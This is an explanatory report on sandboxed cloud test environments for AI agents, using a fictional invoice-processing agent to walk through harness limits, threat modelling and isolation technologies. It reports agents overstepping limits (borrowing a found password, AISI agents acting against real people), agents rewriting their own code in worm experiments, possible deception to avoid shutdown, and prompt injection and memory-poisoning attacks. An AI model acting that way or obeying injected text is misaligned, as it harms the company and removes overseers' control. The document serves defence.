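# Sandboxed cloud environments for testing and limiting AI agents before they get enterprise access

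## What a sandboxed test environment is and what it is for

A sandboxed test environment is a controlled setting, usually in the cloud, where a company tries out an AI agent before letting it work on real systems. An agent is an AI model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using the tools it is connected to. The environment limits what the agent can reach, records what it does and lets an operator stop it. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six cyber security agencies from five countries recommend testing agents in a sandbox before production use. They also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them unrestricted access.

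Suppose a company wants an agent to handle its supplier invoices. (The company and agent are fictional, and their figures are illustrative.) The agent reads emails from suppliers, compares each invoice with the matching purchase order, runs short scripts to check sums and dates, and drafts payments for the accounts team. Similar products already exist. Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent* describes an agent that watches a mailbox for PDF invoices, identifies the supplier, suggests how to book each line and creates a draft purchase invoice. That agent works under its own user identity and cannot post an invoice without human approval. The fictional agent also writes and runs code and drafts payments, so there is more to contain.

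### From model output to a changed record

Suppose a supplier emails an invoice for €4,180 against an order for €3,800, and the invoice shows a different bank account from the one on file. The model never touches the mailbox or the ledger. It only receives and returns text. The software around it, called the harness, does everything else, including passing information to the model, running its tool calls and applying limits. In a separate note on harnesses, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) stresses that capability comes from the engineered system, not the model alone. The same is largely true of control, since nearly every useful limit is applied in the harness or outside it.

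*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces the loop in detail. When an event such as an email arrives, the harness gathers the session history, any stored memory and descriptions of the available tools. It combines these with the standing instructions and the new message, then sends everything to the model. The company can set limits even at this stage. The harness might accept mail only from registered suppliers, or it might leave out the tool for changing bank details, so that the model has no ordinary way to change them.

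The model then returns a tool call, which is a request to run a command, query a service or change something. For this invoice, the first call might be to run a script that recomputes the total, the next to get the purchase order from the accounting system, and the last to draft a payment. Nothing happens in the outside world until the harness acts on a request, so a refused request leaves nothing to undo. The harness can compare the call with an allowlist (a list of permitted tools, commands or destinations, with everything else refused), check the amount against a ceiling, or wait for a person to approve. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) adds limits on the whole loop: a maximum number of steps, a cost ceiling and a timeout. Without them, an agent can loop indefinitely and run up costs.

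The script goes to a sandbox, a restricted place where code runs without free access to the host machine, the network or other workloads. The glossary entry *Sandbox* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes a controlled execution environment that keeps potentially malicious software from accessing any system resources except those it is authorised to use. A common way to build a sandbox is with a container, an isolated group of processes that shares its host's kernel. The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls other programs' access to memory, files and devices. A virtual machine runs a separate operating system with its own kernel. The difference matters because a container's isolation depends on its configuration and is not guaranteed by default, as VMware cautions in its documentation. With any isolation technology, the company can decide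 which files the script can access, how long it runs and what network traffic may leave the sandbox (egress).

To fetch the purchase order, someone or something has to present a credential (a password, key or token that proves to a service who is asking). Where the credential is kept affects how easily an attacker can get it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early design that ran model-written code in the same container as the credentials, so an attacker only had to get the model to read its own environment. Limiting what the tokens could do would have helped, but the company's engineers were reluctant to rely on assumptions about what an increasingly capable model could not do with a limited token. They instead moved the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. For custom tools, a proxy now takes the request, fetches the credential from a vault and calls the outside service, so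 neither the generated code nor the harness ever handles the credential.

The accounting system imposes the last limit by applying the permissions of whatever account the agent uses. The governing principle is least privilege, which NIST's entry *least privilege* defines as restricting users, and processes acting for them, to the minimum access their tasks require. The agencies extend this to time and context, and warn against checking permissions only at start-up. The invoice agent needs to read purchase orders and create payment drafts, but not to approve payments or edit supplier records. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview (preview)* describes a limit of this kind, in which a supplier record the agent creates stays blocked until a person with the right role unblocks it. Such a rule can hold even if the harness has a bug, because the accounting system enforces it independently.

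Finally, the harness receives the result, adds it to the text for the model's next step, and writes the event to a log. Anthropic keeps this log outside both the sandbox and the harness, so a crash in either does not destroy it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs, because a compromised agent could otherwise alter them.

Pirch and colleagues write that a sandbox's isolation protects only if every relevant effect passes through it. All these limits have the same weakness. If the invoice agent's scripts run in a tightly closed container but a separate email tool can send any attachment anywhere, the agent can still send data out by email.

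### Three things called a sandbox

Security engineers use "sandbox" in the sense described above, for a place where untrusted code runs. Vendors of business software often mean a copy of a company's system that staff can experiment on and then delete. Microsoft's *Production and sandbox environments* uses the word this way for Business Central, the accounting product that Payables Agent belongs to. Such a copy can include the company's real production data, so it may contain confidential information.

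Regulators use "sandbox" in a third sense, to mean a legal arrangement. *Article 57* of the EU AI Act requires each member state to have at least one AI regulatory sandbox in operation by 2 August 2027, a year later than the original deadline. In these sandboxes, a developer builds or tests an AI system for a limited time under an authority's supervision, following an agreed plan, and receives a report at the end. A company may well run software sandboxes while taking part, but joining the scheme does not isolate any code.

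Testing the invoice agent requires both the engineers' sandbox and the vendor's copy. A flawless code sandbox protects the host machine, but an agent with a login to the real accounting system can still corrupt real purchase orders. Giving the agent a copied ledger protects the books, but its scripts still expose the machine and its network if they run unconfined. "Test environment" is the more useful term for the whole arrangement, which consists of the code sandbox, the network rules, the copied or simulated systems (stand-in systems), the data, the credentials and the monitoring.

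### What the environment has to do

A test environment has to contain damage, produce evidence and enforce limits. If a script deletes every file it can reach, only disposable files should be lost. The environment records everything the agent does, so the company can judge how often the agent drafts the right payment and how it handles a fraudulent invoice. It also blocks calls that company policy forbids, so staff can see that the rules work before relying on them.

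These jobs can conflict, as Microsoft's copies of Business Central illustrate. When an administrator copies an environment, the software stops scheduled jobs and turns off all agents in the copy. It deletes certain email accounts, removes mail-server details and blocks outbound web calls from extensions until someone approves them. It also resets the service address of a banking extension. A copy with live connections could email real suppliers or contact a real bank during a test.

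But an invoice agent running in that copy has no mail to read. It cannot ask the supplier why the price went up by €380, and no supplier can write back with a plausible story about a new bank account. The company could check whether the agent adds up totals correctly on invoices that a tester enters by hand, but it would learn very little about how the agent handles such a reply, where the risk is greatest. Reconnecting the mailbox would make the test informative again, but the agent could then email a real supplier. The usual solution is to build a simulated mailbox with simulated suppliers, though this takes extra work and the simulation may not be realistic.

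Strict limits can also make a test less informative. If the harness refuses every payment draft above €5,000 (again an illustrative figure), the company learns that the refusal works, but not what the agent would have drafted under a higher limit, which it needs to know before raising the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend evaluating agents at several levels of autonomy and with varying access to tools and resources. For the invoice agent, that probably means running some tests with the limit lifted, where the drafts cannot lead to a payment.

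Realism also matters because agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation, as the agencies warn. A capable model might easily recognise a mock company with three suppliers and an empty sent-mail folder as a test. Its good behaviour there would then be weaker evidence that it would behave well in a real company.

### Why instructions to the model are not a boundary

Writing limits into the model's instructions, such as "never change bank details" or "never pay more than the order", is much easier and worth doing. However, instructions alone do not enforce those limits because of how language models process text.

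A model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stretch of text, and predicts what comes next. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. In a prompt injection attack, someone exploits this by hiding instructions in material the agent reads to divert it from its task. His example is a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a screening system to approve the candidate. An invoice can contain hidden instructions just as easily, and the invoice agent's job is to read documents from outsiders.

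His title makes a comparison with an older flaw, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Developers can fix that flaw properly because databases let them mark input as data that will never be executed. Language models have no equivalent, and David C thinks it quite possible that they never will. Training models to favour their instructions, or marking outside content as data, makes attacks harder, but an attacker who fails can try again, for example by sending another invoice. David C therefore emphasises safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

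Pirch and colleagues reach a similar position by comparing agents with operating systems. A kernel enforces its rules whatever the user does, even if someone has tricked them, and they argue that an agent's runtime should treat the model as that kind of untrusted user. The four open-source agents they examined all fell short. They mixed trusted and untrusted data in a shared context, and they enforced file access at the same privilege level as they processed input. The security guidance in their configuration files was not binding, because only the model enforced it and later text could override it. As an alternative, Zhou and colleagues describe moving such constraints from prompts into declared rules that the harness enforces.

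David C also cites a simple rule from an online discussion that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Applied strictly, this would stop the invoice agent from drafting payments, because a supplier may submit an invoice and ask about it but may not draft a payment from the company's account. Letting the agent draft payments but requiring a person to approve each one keeps its privileges closer to the supplier's, since a draft moves no money, but this relies heavily on the person's review.

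### Harm through access the company granted

Suppose the new bank account on the €4,180 invoice belongs to a fraudster. The agent accepts the explanation in the email and drafts the payment. No part of the sandbox has failed, because the drafting tool is on the allowlist, the credential is valid, the amount is under the ceiling, and the only network traffic goes to the accounting system. If a busy colleague approves the draft, the fraudster gets the money.

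The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give a more elaborate scenario. A company gives a procurement agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits the agent's privileges, which are enough to modify contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert. Because the actions run under a trusted identity, the audit logs look normal. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which a privileged program misuses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

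An agent can do harm through its permissions even if no one breaks in. The agencies describe how an agent meant to maximise a system's uptime might turn off security updates to avoid restarts. In another of their examples, someone asks a patching agent to install an update and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both because it has the write access to do so.

Narrower access could have changed these outcomes, and so could a check on the action itself, such as comparing the bank account with the one on file and having someone phone the supplier if they differ. Stronger isolation would not have changed any of them. Human approval also helps, although Pirch and colleagues point out that people tire of constant permission requests and tend to grant too much. A sandbox can close routes the company never meant to open, though in 2026 some test environments failed to do even that.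 How much damage an agent can do through the routes left open depends on what the company connects to it, so the company should decide that before choosing any isolation technology.

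## Deciding what the environment must withstand

Threat modelling means listing what an agent could damage, by what route and how badly. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend working from current catalogues of attacks on AI systems, such as MITRE ATLAS and those of the OWASP GenAI Security Project, and using threat models to choose test scenarios. These catalogues cover attacks in general, so the company has to add what it stands to lose. For the invoice agent, that includes money, accurate supplier records, confidential prices and bank details, and the machines that run the agent's scripts. The routes include the mailbox, the scripts, every connected tool and anything the agent stores and later rereads.

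*Agents of Chaos* (2026), a review of attacks on agents, links an attack's potential harm to the files, credentials, commands and network resources the agent can use. Sandboxes and approval steps limit what happens after malicious text reaches the model, but do not stop it from getting there. Only 48 of the review's 452 safeguards are containment measures like these, meant for when prevention and detection fail. A threat model should assume that both will sometimes fail.

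### Four causes of the same bad payment

Suppose the agent drafts the €4,180 payment to the wrong bank account. That draft could have several different causes, and a defence against one may not work against another.

The agent may have made a mistake, such as copying the account number from another supplier's invoice. Language models also invent plausible details to fill gaps in their knowledge, and the agencies warn that the system often gives no sign of this. Nobody causes these errors on purpose, so the company can estimate how often they happen by running a few hundred ordinary invoices. Comparing the account number with the one on file would catch the copying mistake.

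An error rate measured on ordinary invoices doesn't predict how often prompt injection will succeed, because an attacker chooses the input and can keep trying. The hidden instructions can also arrive separately from the invoice. *Agents of Chaos* describes an attack called AgentPoison, in which an attacker plants content among the documents an agent searches, and the content takes effect when a matching query retrieves it. If the invoice agent keeps notes on its suppliers, a malicious email could alter those notes and cause a wrong payment weeks later.

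An agent can also overstep its limits to finish its task, with no attacker involved. If the accounting system denies it access to a purchase order, the agent might find a colleague's password in a shared folder and use it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a much more serious case. The institute had given agents internet access during a cyber evaluation, to mirror the tools an attacker would have, and in a small number of runs the agents took sustained action against real people that went beyond their task. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations in response. An invoice agent's job is far less dangerous, but the company should still look for anything within the agent's reach that would help it finish its task but that it should not use. That includes routes left open by accident, which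 *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) distinguishes from cases where agents found their own way past a boundary.

Hostile code can do damage even if the model has good instructions and behaves perfectly. The agencies describe attackers who publish malicious tools under names identical or similar to those of legitimate ones, and tools that load new packages while they run. If the agent's script installs a tampered library for reading PDFs, the library gets all the access the script has.

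These causes can combine. For example, an agent that misremembers a package's name could install a hostile package with a similar name. The causes are still worth separating because they need different tests. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends one exercise in which testers play an outside party attacking the system, and another in which they play the agent's model and try to break out of its limits. For the invoice agent, a tester posing as a supplier would test whether the agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, while a tester playing the model would look for ways to exceed the agent's limits. Neither exercise would measure how often the agent misreads a total.

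### The five risk groups

In their May 2026 guidance, the six agencies sort risks into five groups: privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. These groups don't match the four causes above one to one. Prompt injection and overstepping both come under behaviour, hostile packages under structure, and invented facts mainly under accountability. A company that used only one list could easily miss a risk.

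Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs, or from letting someone else use its identity. An attacker who steals an agent's key can act under its name, and this is easier if the key never changes or several agents share it. The invoice agent should have its own account, because a login borrowed from the accounts team would carry the team's permissions and make the agent's actions hard to tell from theirs.

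For design and configuration, the agencies imagine an agent that sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another company without properly reviewing its privileges, and grants broad access at start-up. An attacker compromises the component. The agent reuses stored permission decisions, so it can call sensitive account functions that should need a fresh check for each request. Poor separation between agents then lets the attacker reach those that handle billing and refunds.

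Behaviour risks include shortcuts that meet the letter of a goal but not its intent, misread requests and deception. The agencies say an agent might misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, or conceal a vulnerability it has found. The environment should therefore be designed so that the company does not rely on the agent's own report of what it did.

Structural risks arise from the connections between agents, tools and the outside world. In the agencies' example, a small flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing unclear tasks to each other until the system runs short of resources. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true, and one picks a malicious or misconfigured tool that feeds harmful instructions back into the system. The outcome can't be traced to a single bug. The wording of a tool's description can also matter, because agents more often choose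 tools with persuasive descriptions.

Accountability risks make it hard to find out why something happened. When several agents share in approving a payment, each sees only part of the decision, and their logs may be fragmented. Recording more does not necessarily solve this, because the one entry that matters can be hard to find in long, repetitive logs.

### The procurement scenario

The agencies list their scenario of the hijacked procurement agent under privilege, though it also involves most of the other groups. In it, the organisation lets the agent manage approvals and vendor communications autonomously, and grants it broad access to reduce friction. Over time, other agents begin to rely on its outputs and trust its actions implicitly.

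The attacker gets in through a tool that the agencies describe as low-risk, then crafts requests that make the agent do things a normal user could not. The agencies say excessive privileges, implicit trust and weak identity controls let one compromise become a much larger one.

The organisation's rating of the tool was also part of the problem. The tool may well have been low-risk on its own, but it was connected to an agent that could approve payments. Similarly, the invoice agent might use a currency converter that handles only public exchange rates. If the converter can send text back to the model, an attacker who compromises it could affect anything the agent can do. A threat model should therefore give a tool the same risk rating as the agent unless something separates the two.

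*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) matches hazards like these to safeguards, drawing partly on the six agencies' guidance. For agents that gain abilities beyond their task, it lists permissions limited to the task and fresh authorisation for each action. Narrower permissions would have reduced the damage in the procurement scenario. Fresh authorisation might not have, because a check of the agent's identity alone would also approve the attacker's requests. The check would also have to cover where the request came from or whether the action made sense.

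### Guidance for riskier tests

The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance *Securing AI testing environments*, dated 12 November 2026, is for organisations that are assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and agents or building these systems into cyber defence work. It focuses on higher-risk tests, where an agent can run code or has access to tools, credentials or networks, or where testers have reduced or disabled the model's safeguards to find out everything it can do. It does not cover production environments.

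The agency lists four key actions. Organisations should model how agents could misuse tools, permissions or network access. They should limit permissions and use short-lived credentials that they can revoke quickly. They should test emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. They should also fix vulnerabilities and apply the lessons of incidents and evaluations to later tests. Belfiore (2026) reports in *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* that US agencies have a separate guide for incidents in which an agent acts without authorisation during training or evaluation.

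The agency also cautions against relying solely on prompts or the model's built-in safeguards. iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed* reports that the agency takes a similar position and urges organisations to put controls in the harness. The argument is even stronger for the tests this guidance covers, because the model's refusals can't keep a test safe if testers have turned them off to see what the model can do.

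All four actions are also sensible for an invoice agent, because it runs code, uses tools and works with company systems, even though nobody is testing its hacking skills and its safeguards stay on. The exclusion of production matters more than these differences. A company that follows the guidance closely will have a safer test, but it will still have to decide what access the agent should get afterwards. The six-agency guidance addresses that separately, with phased deployment.

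The threat model should cover what the model can do as well as what the company wants it to do. The invoice agent's job is harmless, but the company may build it on a general-purpose model that can hack. Kervin (2026) reports in *Scientists want tighter controls after AI containment failures* that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and more than 400 colleagues want such models to have no internet access by default.

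Canada's guidance aims more broadly to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. Researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, developed it, and the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute, a federal government body, published it. The University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment* describes a playbook that organisations can adapt to their own level of risk. For a company with an invoice agent, this is probably a better starting point than rules for tests of hacking ability, because the company can match its precautions to the harm it faces.

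The experiments in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) are near the top of any such range of risk because they involved agents that try to break into computers and copy themselves. On several occasions, an agent modified its own code after a failed attempt, so the researchers did not treat any protection inside the agent's virtual machine as a security boundary. They enforced the limits from the host, where the agent could not reach them. The host blocked outgoing traffic by default, and a store of previously downloaded software replaced the live internet. Another check prevented anyone from accidentally running the agent outside the sandbox.

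An invoice agent does not need every one of these layers, but keeping the controls where the agent cannot change them takes little work and is useful at any level of risk. If the €5,000 payment limit is in a file that the agent's scripts can edit, those scripts could raise it.

### Scoring the invoice agent's actions

To decide where to focus its effort, the company needs a way to compare the agent's actions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measurements, defines risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its expected severity. Suppose an agent breaks a rule on 10 of 100 test invoices, with an average severity of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its risk is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. If another agent breaks a rule on only one of the 100 invoices, but with a severity of 1, its risk is also 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The company might be able to tolerate the first agent's small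 errors but not the second agent's single severe one, so the product alone is a poor basis for choosing controls.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) ranks agents by their autonomy, the reversibility of their actions and the scope of what they can reach. It measures autonomy as the number of steps between human checks, and more steps make harm more likely. For illustration, if each step had an independent 0.1% chance of a harmful action, 20 steps without a check would have about a 2% chance of at least one. The paper contrasts an agent that drafts internal memos with one that makes irreversible external payments with little review. They belong in different tiers even if they use the same model.

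The same approach works for an agent's individual actions. The table below gives illustrative scores, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), for the worst plausible result of each action with no limits in place. For reach, 1 means a single record, 2 means effects on later transactions, and 3 means other systems or people outside the company. For difficulty of undoing, 1 means easy, 2 means possible with some work or loss, and 3 means practically impossible. For data, 1 means public information, 2 means ordinary business information, and 3 means bank details, personal data or credentials.

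| Action | Reach | Difficulty of undoing | Data | Main limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Read a purchase order | 1 | 1 | 2 | Read-only access |
| Read a supplier's email | 1 | 1 | 3 | Treat the contents as untrusted |
| Draft a payment | 1 | 1 | 3 | Bank account check and human approval |
| Change a supplier's bank details | 2 | 2 | 3 | Withhold the permission |
| Email a supplier | 3 | 3 | 3 | Restrict recipients and check contents |
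| Release a payment | 3 | 3 | 3 | Withhold the permission |
| Run a generated script | 3 | 3 | 3 | Strongest isolation |
| Install a software package | 3 | 3 | 3 | Strongest isolation and approved packages only |

Four actions get the highest score in every column, but only two, running a script and installing a package, call for the strongest isolation. A payment or an email has a known form and must leave the company to be useful, so the company can check the recipient or withhold the action from the agent altogether. A script can do anything its environment permits, and nobody can list all the possibilities beforehand. The same is true of a package, and a package is also written by a stranger.

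The financial stability paper argues that detection and recovery are provably insufficient for harms that are irreversible and larger than the organisation is willing to accept. The organisation must either withhold the permission or send the action down a separate path that involves no agent and has its own authorisation. Releasing payments can cause such harm, so the company leaves it to the accounts team's existing approval process. Someone also has to decide in advance which of the agent's permitted actions need approval. According to CyberScoop, the six-agency guidance gives that decision to the system's designers, not the agent.

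Actions with low scores can also be harmful in combination. Reading an email changes nothing, but it can expose the model to a stranger's instructions. If the agent can also send email, those instructions could lead it to send one supplier another's prices. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* advises organisations to consider the harm their agents could do with all their available actions combined. The company should go through the table again, considering the actions in pairs and starting with any that take in outside material and any that send something out.

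It can also rescore each row with the planned limits in place. Suppose every script runs in a disposable sandbox that holds only one invoice and has no credentials or network access. The script's scores for reach and difficulty of undoing fall to 1, but its data score stays at 3 because the invoice includes bank details. The lower scores are valid only if the sandbox contains the script, even when the script runs a package written to break out.

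## Isolating generated code from the machines that run it

Whether a sandbox can contain such a package depends mainly on what separates the package from the host's kernel. A program must make a system call to open a file, send data or start another program, and the kernel carries out or rejects each call. Isolation technologies differ in how many of these calls reach the host's kernel.

Sharing a kernel is a reasonable risk when the company trusts the source of every program on the machine. But an agent may run a script that nobody has read, and a supplier's email may have influenced what the model wrote. *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out that containers on one machine all send their requests to the same kernel, so a kernel flaw that affects one affects all of them. If the invoice agent's host also runs the harness and the log collector, such a flaw could put the company's evidence at risk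 along with the invoice.

Superuser, a publication of the foundation behind the isolation project Kata Containers, warns that an attacker who escapes a container could compromise the system that controls a cluster of machines. The foundation has an interest in that argument because Kata gives each workload its own kernel. But *Profiling the Energy Consumption of Serverless Functions with Joule Profiler* (2026) also rates container isolation as weaker than a virtual machine's.

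### What stands between the code and the host

The lightest approach runs the script as an ordinary process on the host and has the kernel restrict what it can do. On Linux, Landlock limits which files and network ports a process can use, and seccomp filters its system calls. Apple's Seatbelt does a similar job on macOS. Nothing has to boot, and the slowdown can be small. *Sandlock* (2026) tested a tool of this kind on Redis, an in-memory database, with 50 clients sending 100,000 small requests. 99% of requests finished within 0.51 milliseconds with the restrictions and within 0.49 milliseconds without them.

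These restrictions protect only the files and connections that the rules cover, and the process still shares the host's kernel. They suit a coding assistant on a developer's laptop, which needs the developer's files and tools to be useful. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) rates containers as weaker than small virtual machines but does not rank Seatbelt, because its position depends on the threat model.

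Containers go further by giving a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and other running processes. Linux provides these separate views through namespaces and caps processor and memory use through cgroups. This keeps workloads from interfering with each other, but they still share the kernel. Khan (2026), in *Decomposing Docker Container Startup Performance*, measured a start-up time of 1,157 milliseconds on a cloud hard disk and about 570 milliseconds on a cloud solid-state disk. In the Redis test, Docker's containers reached about 76% of the unrestricted throughput. Redis spends most of its time answering network requests, so a script that adds up an invoice would probably slow down much less. Containers suit code that the company has written or reviewed, such as the harness or a simulated mailbox.

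The word "container" can also refer to a way of packaging software. Amazon's Lambda service, for example, accepts container images but runs them in virtual machines. A vendor may therefore say that an agent's code "runs in a container" whether or not the code shares a kernel with anything else.

gVisor puts a second kernel, written as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. It intercepts the container's system calls and handles them itself, passing on a narrower set of requests to the host. The host's kernel is still underneath, but hostile code has much less direct contact with it. In *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment of healthcare agents, gVisor added about 2 to 5 milliseconds to each new network connection and made sequential file reads about 20 to 40% slower. The agents' model calls took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly have noticed.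 A job that makes system calls constantly, such as compiling a large program, would suffer more. gVisor suits short scripts like the invoice agent's, especially where the company already runs containers.

A microVM is a small, fast-starting virtual machine with its own kernel. The script's system calls go to that kernel instead of the host's. The microVM and the host share only the hardware and the virtual machine monitor, the host program that runs the microVM. Amazon built a monitor called Firecracker for Lambda and left out everything that short jobs don't need, including support for USB devices and graphics processors. *Tracekit Box* gives Firecracker's boot time as the low hundreds of milliseconds. A conventional virtual machine took about 6.5 seconds to boot in tests for *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), mostly because it had to start emulated hardware, firmware and a full operating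 system.

Kata Containers wraps each container in a lightweight virtual machine, which gives it a separate kernel while letting a company keep its container tools. The slowdown depends on the workload. *Shielded but Lightweight* (2026) compared three ways of running the web server Nginx, and Kata had the lowest throughput at almost every file size. Serving files involves constant input and output, which virtual machines slow down. MicroVMs best suit code from unknown sources, including any package the agent chooses to install, unless the code needs a graphics processor that the chosen virtual machine monitor doesn't support.

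WebAssembly is a portable format for compiled programs, which run inside a host program called a runtime. A program can use only the files and functions that the runtime gives it. *Kirin* (2026) attributes the format's low overhead to enforcing these permissions without the kernel switches that slow containers during input, output and start-up. Programs still share the runtime and the kernel beneath it, so a bug in the runtime could break the isolation. Existing software also needs a WebAssembly version, which some libraries, such as those for reading PDFs, may lack. The format suits small, fixed functions, such as verifying the check digits in a bank account number, better than arbitrary scripts written by an agent.

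### How much of the host the code can reach

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, tested five sandbox products on the same kind of machine, each with its default settings. They ran a simple command and a short Python data analysis 100 times each, and counted how many different kinds of system call each product made to the host's kernel.

| Isolation | Product | Simple command | Data analysis |
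|---|---|---:|---:|
| Container | Daytona | 57 | 62 |
| User-space kernel | gVisor | 33 | 41 |
| MicroVM (libkrun) | microsandbox | 22 | 25 |
| MicroVM (Firecracker) | E2B | 13 | 13 |
| MicroVM (Cloud Hypervisor) | Arrakis | 5 | 8 |

The microVM figures barely change with the workload because the microVM's own kernel handles the extra requests, which is the practical benefit of a separate kernel.

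However, these counts come from well-behaved programs, and hostile code could make calls that a data analysis doesn't need. A filter on the isolation software sets the upper limit on the kinds of call that can be made. Firecracker's default filter allowed 55 and gVisor's allowed 84, but the container product and one of the microVM products had no such filter on the processes that the researchers examined. Buying a microVM product therefore doesn't guarantee a particular level of protection.

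Update speed varies even more. When flaws went through coordinated disclosure, the makers of the underlying isolation software typically had a fix ready at once. Products built on that software lagged by zero to more than 471 days, and outsiders couldn't tell which version one hosted service was running. A company comparing products should probably ask about updates before boot times.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov decline to combine their measurements into a ranking. They assume that one organisation runs untrusted code on its own machines, and they don't examine whether one customer of a shared service could reach another. A company that plans to rent sandboxes would need separate evidence on that.

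### What coding agents provide by themselves

A company that buys a ready-made agent also gets any isolation built into the agent's harness. For *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) read the source code of eleven coding agents. The safeguards range from those of Mini-SWE-Agent, which limit only cost and the number of steps, to those of OpenAI's Codex CLI, which combine policy rules, a language model that reviews approval requests, and an operating-system sandbox for three platforms.

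Mini-SWE-Agent has about 100 lines of code, but its reported scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, are in the same range as those of systems roughly a thousand times larger. The scores come from different models and dates, so they don't show that the agents are equally good. Still, an agent can evidently perform well with almost no safety controls of its own, so a company can't tell how well an agent is isolated from how well it performs.

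*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) studied 13 open-source coding agents and lists execution isolation among the features where their designs converge. That seems to contradict the wide range that Barbaste and colleagues found, but the samples differ. Rombaut's agents came out between June 2023 and March 2025, and many exist mainly to run benchmarks, which tend to dictate how code runs. This may have made their designs more alike. Barbaste and colleagues' eleven agents also include the major AI companies' own products, whose designers had more freedom.

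Users often don't add the isolation that the harness lacks. In an informal survey by Prasakis, fewer than 40% of the people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. This is weak evidence, because only 68 respondents used such agents and he recruited them from his own network, a start-up community and a university course. He notes that the built-in sandboxes of Codex, Claude Code and Gemini rely on a shared kernel or a language runtime. For an invoice agent that may install packages from strangers, the company should treat a built-in sandbox as an extra layer and put its own isolation around it.

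### From image to deletion

A sandbox starts from an image, a packaged file system containing the programs and libraries the code needs. An example configuration in *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) identifies the image by its digest, a fingerprint computed from its contents. If someone alters the image, its digest no longer matches the one in the configuration. A label such as "latest" doesn't provide this check, because someone can later attach it to a different image.

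The invoice agent's image could include Python and a reviewed library for reading PDFs, since the company knows roughly what the scripts will do. General-purpose agents are harder to prepare for. *Readie* (2026) analysed 6,833 sessions in which agents ran code and found that the agents kept requesting new packages after the first turn, because each step depended on the last one's output. Downloading packages on request slowed start-up, and so did using one large image that contained them all. Khan found that image size hardly mattered, but his images ranged only from 5 to 155 megabytes, and an image meant to cover every task could be far larger.

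Next, the harness supplies the files the agent needs: one invoice and its purchase order, both read-only, plus a small scratch folder. Every extra connection to the host weakens the separation, however strong the virtual machine is. Docker's sandboxes, for example, can include a folder of agent skills that persists on the host and that the agent can write to. They can also use the host's SSH agent, a program that holds a developer's keys, so that code in the sandbox can sign with the keys without seeing them. Both features are convenient for software development, but the invoice agent needs neither.

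Podala Narasimha's example configuration also limits the code to one processor core, 1 GiB of memory and 512 MiB of temporary storage. It runs the code without administrator rights and withholds the token that would give the code access to the cluster's control system. The company should also limit how long each script can run. As an illustration, 60 seconds would be generous for checking an invoice.

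The harness then runs the script and returns the result to the model. A hostile package could have written that result, so if the harness accepts free text, the model could receive a prompt injection. Restricting the result to a total, a currency code and a yes or no for each check leaves little room for one. The numbers could still be wrong, so the accounting system should check the total independently before anyone approves a payment.

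Finally, the environment deletes the sandbox, along with its scratch folder, any processes still running, and any changes the script made inside it. The harness keeps the result and the logs elsewhere.

### Fresh and persistent sandboxes

Sources disagree on how often to delete a sandbox. Google's *Unleashing autonomous AI agents* (2025) is the strictest, saying that each tool call needs its own sandbox for security. Podala Narasimha recommends one per session, warning that a sandbox kept across users lets material from one session contaminate another. Kubernetes (2026), however, describes agents as long-running workers that need somewhere to keep their files, may sit idle for hours and should resume exactly where they left off.

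How long a sandbox should last depends on what the agent has to remember. A coding agent may spend days on one project, so rebuilding its workspace for every command would waste a lot of time. The invoice agent can finish one invoice before it starts the next. If it used a single sandbox all week, a tampered PDF library that arrived on Monday could alter every supplier's totals until Friday. With one sandbox per invoice, scripts that check the same invoice can share files, and nothing carries over to the next invoice. The agent can store anything it needs to remember, such as a supplier's usual date format, in a record outside the sandbox that staff can inspect.

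Vendors offer several kinds of persistence, and the differences matter for security. Daytona's *Persistence* distinguishes files, memory (including running processes and open connections) and external storage that outlasts the sandbox. Tensorlake's *sandbox lifecycle faq* contrasts unnamed sandboxes, which run until someone ends them or they time out, with named ones that users can suspend and resume. In a persistent sandbox from Vercel, each session starts from the saved state of the last one, so testers have to choose a clean start if they want one.

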